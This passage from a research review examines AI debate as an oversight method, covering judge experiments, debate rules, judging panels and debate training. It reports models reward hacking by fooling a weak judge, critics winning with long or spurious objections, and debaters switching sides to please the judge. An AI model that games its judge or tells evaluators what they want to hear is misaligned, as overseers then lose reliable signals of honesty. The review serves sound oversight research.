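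The evidence from juries is mixed. According to the Fahs-Beck Fund's *Mock jurors judgments about opposing scientific experts*, cross-examination helped jurors recognise a poor expert, especially jurors less inclined to think hard about the testimony. Cross-examination exposes particular weaknesses, so it is closer than a rival opinion to what a good debater does.

Missing facts mattered in the experiments with hidden stories. Michael and colleagues found that in 52% of the human consultancies that judges got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. This was the most common error in Khan and colleagues' consultancies too. In a debate, an opponent who has read the story can quote the missing passage. In the COVID-19 experiments, two AI raters agreed that the speakers had used conflicting evidence in 67% of debates, compared with 43% to 56% of consultancies.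 Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack, and less when it has to change a belief they already hold.

The amount of evidence can't be the whole explanation, though. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, human consultants quoted more of the story per round than two debaters did together (402 characters against 362), yet judges did worse with consultants. The researchers think a debater's claim gains credibility when an opponent who knows the story doesn't dispute it. If so, even an opponent's silence helps the judge, who can assume the opponent would have objected to a lie.

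Disagreement without much new information seems to have mixed effects. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people advice from one, three or five AI advisers on questions such as whether a defendant would reoffend. Each adviser gave a prediction and a short explanation. A single dissenting adviser eased the pressure to conform, but wide disagreement confused people and made them worse at deciding when to rely on the advice. The experimenters varied the number of advisers but didn't control how much they disagreed, which depended on the case. Cases that split the advisers were probably harder, which could account for some of the confusion.

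Both mechanisms probably operate, and which matters more probably depends on the task. Facts matter most when the judge cannot see any of the evidence. When judges already have a belief and the AI is trying to talk them out of it, much of the protection may come from hearing that someone else shares that belief.

### An experiment to separate them

An experiment could test this by keeping one adviser's messages fixed and changing only what accompanies them. The adviser defends the right answer to half of the judges and the wrong answer to the other half. Each judge takes part once, in one of five groups:

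1. **Alone.** The judge reads only the adviser's messages.
2. **Bare dissent.** A second AI states the opposite answer after each message, just as firmly, but gives no reasons.
3. **Facts alone.** The judge also reads a background note with the facts that an opponent would use. The note takes no side.
4. **Separate case.** A second AI argues for the opposite answer with those facts but never refers to the adviser's messages.
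5. **Reply.** The second AI uses the same facts to answer the adviser's messages point by point.

All the facts should be true, including those that favour the wrong answer, so that judges can't find the right side by spotting inventions.

If an opponent works by cancelling certainty, bare dissent should provide most of the protection that a full reply does, but it should also make judges resist a correct adviser more. If an opponent works by supplying facts, the background note should raise *d*′ about as much as a full reply, and bare dissent should leave it unchanged. If the reply helps much more than the separate case, that would support Michael and colleagues' idea that claims need to survive an answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* offers a hint from AI judges on programming problems. Adding a second consultant that worked independently did not close the gap between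 consultancy and debate, but both consultants chose their own answers and could agree.

Detecting small effects would take many judges. Each group would need about 320 judges who start out right and then face a wrong adviser to give an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 51% to 40% in the share who are misled. In Rahman and colleagues' consultancies, 140 of 448 sessions had a judge who started out right and a wrong adviser. At that rate, each group would need about 1,000 people, and the whole experiment about 5,000.

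Researchers could test the role of consistency by rerunning the first two groups with a different adviser, the erratic AI from the experiment proposed earlier, which changes its stated view for no visible reason. If bare dissent protects judges by making the adviser seem less certain, it should help much less when the adviser's own changes of view have already done so.

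## Debate rules: assigned positions, concessions, panels and training

Adding an opponent helps the judge only if honesty gives a debater some advantage. Irving and colleagues based their proposal on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, training debaters to win should teach them to be honest, because opponents would expose their lies.

The claim is about arguments, but judges may also respond to how firm each side looks. Suppose a judge sides with the honest debater whenever

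*a* + *w*(*f*ₕ − *f*ₗ) > 0,

where *a* is the honest debater's advantage in argument, *f*ₕ and *f*ₗ are how firm the honest debater and the liar seem, and *w* is the weight the judge puts on firmness. If the two seem equally firm, only the arguments matter. But if the honest debater admits a weak point and the liar admits nothing, the liar can win with worse arguments. The debate experiments did not measure *w*, though the slide experiments suggest that it is above zero for people. The rules of a debate affect both how firm each side looks and whether its firmness means anything.

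### Committing to an answer

The 2018 proposal included a small experiment that supports one kind of consistency. Two programs with access to an image of a handwritten digit took turns revealing pixels to the judge, an image classifier that received only those pixels. One program argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. In one version, the program arguing for a wrong digit had to name it at the start, and the judge chose between the two named digits. In the other, that program named no digit and won if the judge chose any wrong one.

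| Pixels revealed | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest side wins, liar uncommitted | Honest side wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Commitment hurts the liar because an uncommitted liar can switch to whichever of the nine wrong digits fits the revealed pixels. It doesn't hurt the honest program, because the right digit doesn't change. But firmness could not sway the classifier, so the experiment shows the benefit of commitment without its possible downside. The honest program also had the right answer from the start, whereas having to commit does hurt a debater that starts out honestly mistaken.

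### Who picks the side

In most of the experiments with human judges, the researchers assigned the debaters their answers. Irving and colleagues instead intended debaters to choose their own answers, and both may choose the same one, so neither has to lie.

If an AI is usually right, the side it chooses is evidence about the correct answer in a way that an assigned side is not. But if the rules then forbid it to switch, the fact that it keeps defending that side adds no further evidence, just as with an assigned position.

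Letting the AI choose its side makes consultancy look better, but only when the AI chooses correctly. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) found that AI judges did slightly better with consultancy than with debate when the AI had picked the right side, and much worse when it had picked the wrong one. As a hypothetical example, if consultancy were 2 points better when the AI was right and 20 points worse when it was wrong, it would beat debate overall only if the AI were right more than about 91% of the time.

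Models may also choose a side to suit the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested this with 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. They first asked four models for their views and kept only questions on which each model's answer stayed stable when the question was reworded. They then told a model to persuade a judge who would probably disagree with its view, and let it pick a side. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might face a vindictive judge who approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the judge's side, but rarely abandoned their own view when the prompt left out the description of the judge. The difference was significant in both debate and consultancy (*p* < 0.0001).

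A side chosen this way reflects the audience more than the question. Researchers could reduce this effect by asking for the model's answer before mentioning a judge. Hiding the judge's opinions would also help, although a model trained against many similar judges might still learn what they tend to believe.

### Arguing for one's own view

Carro and colleagues also tested whether models argue better for what they believe. Four models debated both sides of each question, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the judge. The researchers rated the models by their wins and losses, using a version of chess's Elo system. All four had higher ratings when they argued for their own view. Yet when GPT-5 compared arguments that the same model had written for opposite sides, it tended to prefer those that went against the model's own view, rating them clearer, more relevant and better supported (*p* < 0.0001 for each).

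The researchers think the higher ratings support the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. They suggest the other result may occur because lying takes more effort and so produces more elaborate arguments, though they doubt this carries over from people to AI.

The judge's own opinions could explain both results more simply. On a typical question, Haiku chose the same side in about 78% to 86% of its verdicts, whoever was arguing, so it seems to have had a fixed opinion on many of them. It probably shared many of the debaters' views, since some questions had conventional answers, such as whether a judge should take a bribe. A model would then win more often when arguing its own view because Haiku already agreed with it, and good arguments for the other side would lose for the same reason. Researchers could rule this out by measuring Haiku's views first and looking only at questions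 where it disagreed with the debater.

Firmness can't explain the difference, because every debater had instructions to stay consistent and never concede. The questions also have no agreed right answer, so the experiment couldn't measure whether judges ended up closer to the truth.

### Turn order and number of rounds

When debaters take turns, the second speaker gets an extra chance to rebut and makes a final statement that nobody answers. In Carro and colleagues' alternating debates, the second speaker won significantly more than half the time in five of the six model pairings. The judge may have been swayed by the extra rebuttal or by the unanswered final statement.

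Simultaneous turns remove this advantage, but one side's argument still has to come first in the transcript. Carro and colleagues (2026) found that small AI judges strongly favoured whichever argument came first. Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the correct side came first and 42.4% when it came second. Claude Sonnet 4 showed no reliable effect of order. Showing each debate in both orders to different judges therefore seems a sensible precaution.

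More rounds give a debater more chances to answer objections, but also more chances to repeat itself. The evidence on their value is mixed:

- Michael and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which debates of one or two turns did not significantly improve human judges' accuracy.
- *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that, with AI judges, a single critique gave most of the benefit and later rebuttals made no measurable difference.
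- Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, found that an extra round could make up for a weaker AI judge during training.

Irving and colleagues suggest asking the judge for a verdict after each statement. If every statement still swings the verdict at the end of the debate, the procedure isn't working. This check could also help detect whether a debater's firmness is swaying the judge, since a judge who keeps moving towards a debater that has stopped offering anything new is probably responding to something other than evidence.

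### Conceding a point and conceding the case

A debater can concede a point and keep its answer, or concede the whole case. Irving and colleagues' design allows the second, since a debater resigns if it sees no way to change the judge's mind. Their rules discourage the first, because a debater can win by exposing a flaw in just one of its opponent's arguments, even if the others are sound. This keeps debates short, but it gives an honest debater with three good arguments and a bad one a reason to defend the bad one. Irving and colleagues also wanted judges to vote automatically against any debater caught lying, a rule that Michael and colleagues dropped. If judges confuse mistakes with lies, that rule gives debaters another reason not to admit mistakes.

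Irving and colleagues offer three partial remedies:

- **Stated confidence.** Debaters say how sure they are of each point, so an opponent can attack a weak point only if its author overstated it.
- **Justified ignorance.** A debater may argue that nobody can answer the question with confidence, and the judge rewards it if the argument succeeds. The difficulty is to stop "we can't know" from winning every debate.
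- **Fresh debaters.** A new pair of agents makes each pair of statements, so the seventh has no reason to defend a mistake by the second. The judge then has to score single statements, which may be harder than judging a whole debate.

In Carro and colleagues' 2026 experiments, by contrast, debaters could not concede, and every argument had to fit a broad belief behind their assigned answer. In the debate on supersonic aircraft, one side pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other had to argue as if nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and wrote that a government cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist.

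This kind of consistency is the least persuasive, much like calling a blue slide plain green. A liar with more freedom could admit that Concorde flew and dispute only why the United States restricted such flights. The rule may therefore have made the liars easier to catch. If so, the rise in readers' accuracy overstates how well debate would protect them from a liar that concedes what everyone knows. An experiment could test this by letting half the debaters concede points while keeping their answer.

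### Panels of people

Irving and colleagues worried that judges would believe whatever they wanted to hear, and suggested taking a majority vote of several judges. Carro and colleagues tested this by sorting 216 of their judges into 72 groups of three who had read the same debate. The members of each group never met, and the researchers combined their answers afterwards, either by simple majority or by giving confident judges more weight.

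| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 43.1% | 62.5% | .028 |
| Votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | .028 |

These *p*-values compare groups before and after the debate, so they don't show that voting beats individual judgment or that weighting beats a simple majority. At the end, the weighted vote was right in 47 groups and the simple vote in 45.

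Most of voting's advantage over single judges is what arithmetic predicts. Across the three experiments that supplied the groups, 190 of 324 people (58.6%) were right after reading a debate. If three such judges make independent mistakes, their majority is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*) = 62.8%,

almost exactly the result for simple voting. The same formula makes a group worse than its members when *p* is below one half. Groups in which most members began with a false general belief about the technology were still right only 44% of the time after the debate, even with weighted votes.

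Discussion made judges more confident but not more accurate. Another part of the study put 127 people in chat rooms of two to four judges, with a coordinator, for three to ten minutes. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2% after the discussion, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Another 105 people each talked with two AI judges, one arguing for each statement. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which could easily be due to chance.

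### Panels of AI judges

The AI panels are closer to the classic experiments, because the judges could see who disagreed with whom. The researchers told some judges to start from a true general belief about the technology and others to start from a false one, and one side outnumbered the other by one judge. Each judge read the debate and gave an answer, and the panel then held three rounds of discussion. Some panels consisted of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, while diverse panels mixed five models, with a different demographic profile for each judge.

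| Comparison | Share who switched | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Minority and majority judges, three copies, free to disagree | 25.1% and 8.2% | < .001 |
| Minority and majority judges, three copies, had to agree | 53.8% and 5.1% | < .001 |
| Minority judges with the true belief and with the false belief, three copies, free to disagree | 29.3% and 21.1% | .55 |
| The same comparison, allowing for confidence | Odds 2.07 times as high with the true belief | .22 |

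Minority judges clearly gave way more than majority judges. It is much less certain that correct minorities gave way more than mistaken ones, and the difference could be due to chance. In three-judge panels of copies, 25.8% of minority judges with the true belief gave up a right answer, while 17.7% of those with the false belief adopted one. In diverse three-judge panels the order reversed, to 18.7% and 25.8%, but the change was not significant (*p* = .21). With seven judges, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6% for copies but 11.1% and 27.8% for diverse panels, a significant reversal (*p* < .001).

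Discussion also raised the accuracy of diverse seven-judge panels from 58.3% to 64.3% (*p* = .006), while the accuracy of panels made up of seven copies of the same judge slipped from 50.9% to 48.1% (*p* = .13). Diversity may not be the cause. The instruction to hold a false belief worked least well on judges in diverse panels, so they may have been easier to correct because they held that belief less strongly. A better test would match the two kinds of panel on how strongly the judges held their starting beliefs.

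Requiring three copies to agree cut accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0% (*p* = .022). But the researchers marked as wrong the 4.1% of panels that never agreed, which could account for much of the drop. Even so, the rule produced unanimous verdicts by making more than half the dissenters switch, which destroys information about how uncertain the panel was.

Weighting votes by confidence is riskier with AI judges than with people. Among AI judges that started with a false belief, those that reached the right answer were usually less confident than those that got it wrong, so a weighted vote would give the mistaken judges more weight.

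### Training against a judge

In training, a debater's reward depends on the judge's verdicts, so any weakness in the judge can shape what the debater learns. A model is reward hacking when it raises its reward by exploiting such a weakness instead of doing the task better.

Kenton and colleagues trained a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics problems. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, judged the answers and did not change during training. In the baseline, the model wrote a solution and earned a reward if the judge accepted it. In debate, the same model also played a critic that replied to the solution. The judge voted eight times on each exchange. The model earned a reward as solver equal to the share of votes for the solution, and a reward as critic equal to the remaining share.

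Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the share of right answers fell, so the model was learning to fool the judge. With a critic, the judge's verdicts matched the right answers for much longer, and the model's accuracy stayed near its peak of 74.7%. The baseline reached 72.6% and training on the known answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between them. Its stability may matter more than the extra two points, because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when to stop training.

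When Kenton and colleagues set no word limit, critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured longer critiques. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but sometimes left the critic too little room to explain. Kenton and colleagues also describe another team's work, in which critics learned to win with spurious objections.

Training might select for unwarranted firmness in the same way, because the critic is rewarded when the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Suppose the judge rejects a correct solution 2% of the time if the critic confirms it and 10% of the time if the critic attacks it. The critic's expected reward is then 0.02 for confirming the solution and 0.10 for attacking it. One of the prompts that Kenton and colleagues tried told the critic to confirm correct solutions, but the critic still got a reward only when the judge rejected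 them.

The length problem is a measured case of training exploiting a cue unrelated to truth. That firmness is another such cue is conjecture, because the researchers did not measure how firmly the critic argued. The judge's stable performance under a word limit is some evidence against serious harm in this setting, though mathematical claims are easier to check than most. Kenton and colleagues' setup could test the idea directly. At several points in training, researchers could calculate

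P(critic attacks | solution wrong) / P(critic attacks | solution right).

This measure works like the hold ratio for a model under challenge. If it fell towards 1 while the critic kept winning, training would be rewarding less and less informative opposition.

A judge who checks claims should be harder to exploit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined this on programming and logic problems, without training any model. A critic chose whether to agree with a proposed answer and could not switch afterwards. Judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy in three of five model pairings, and there was no clear difference in the other two. In those three pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often with debate.

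Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the unsuccessful pairings, the critic had no such advantage, and judges checked far less once it joined in, treating its disagreement as testimony. An impression of firmness could matter most when a judge relies on testimony, because the judge then has to decide whom to trust. But the experiment had only five pairings, and the two conditions failed together, so it can't show whether checking matters on its own.

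Carro and colleagues give another reason for caution about AI judges. When the judges weren't told what to believe, GPT-5.2 became more accurate after reading debates (84.9% to 90.4%, *p* = .044), but Gemma 3 4B became much less accurate (72.3% to 47.5%, *p* < .01). *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out how a developer might argue that a debate-trained system is safe. The argument depends on the claim that doing well at debate implies being mostly honest, but doing well with a judge like Gemma would imply very little about honesty.

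### Practical rules for judging

Recording the judge's view before and after a debate is the easiest rule to adopt. Rahman et al. and Carro et al. both did this and found that consultancy misled about as many people as it corrected. They could not have seen this from final answers alone. Stating a view first might also make judges more inclined to defend it, but this has not been tested. A test would need a comparison group that answers only after the debate.

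Voting before discussion has reasonable support. Discussion did not make people more accurate, and three copies of an AI judge were significantly more accurate when they voted than when they had to discuss and agree. The human evidence is indirect because the researchers assembled the voting groups after the fact. A direct test would randomly assign real groups to vote first or talk first. Until then, recording each judge's private vote before discussion takes little effort and preserves any dissent that the discussion later removes.

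Crediting debaters for concessions is untested. It would give honest debaters a reason to admit weak points, but a debater could also concede harmless points to look fair. Mugny's results suggest that this tactic might work on people. Scoring debaters' stated confidence on questions with known answers would be harder to exploit. Under the logarithmic rule that Michael and colleagues used for judges, a debater would lose about 1.3 points for a false claim made with 60% confidence and about 6.6 for one made with 99% confidence. Researchers would then have to test whether the habit of stating confidence accurately carries over to questions without known answers.

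Asking judges for a second verdict a few weeks later is also untested in debates. If firmness mainly creates a brief impression, its effect should fade by then, but judges may also forget the decisive facts. Researchers could compare judges who had switched to the right answer with those who had switched to the wrong one. If the mistaken switches reversed more often, the later verdict would make a better training reward, though developers would have to wait for it.
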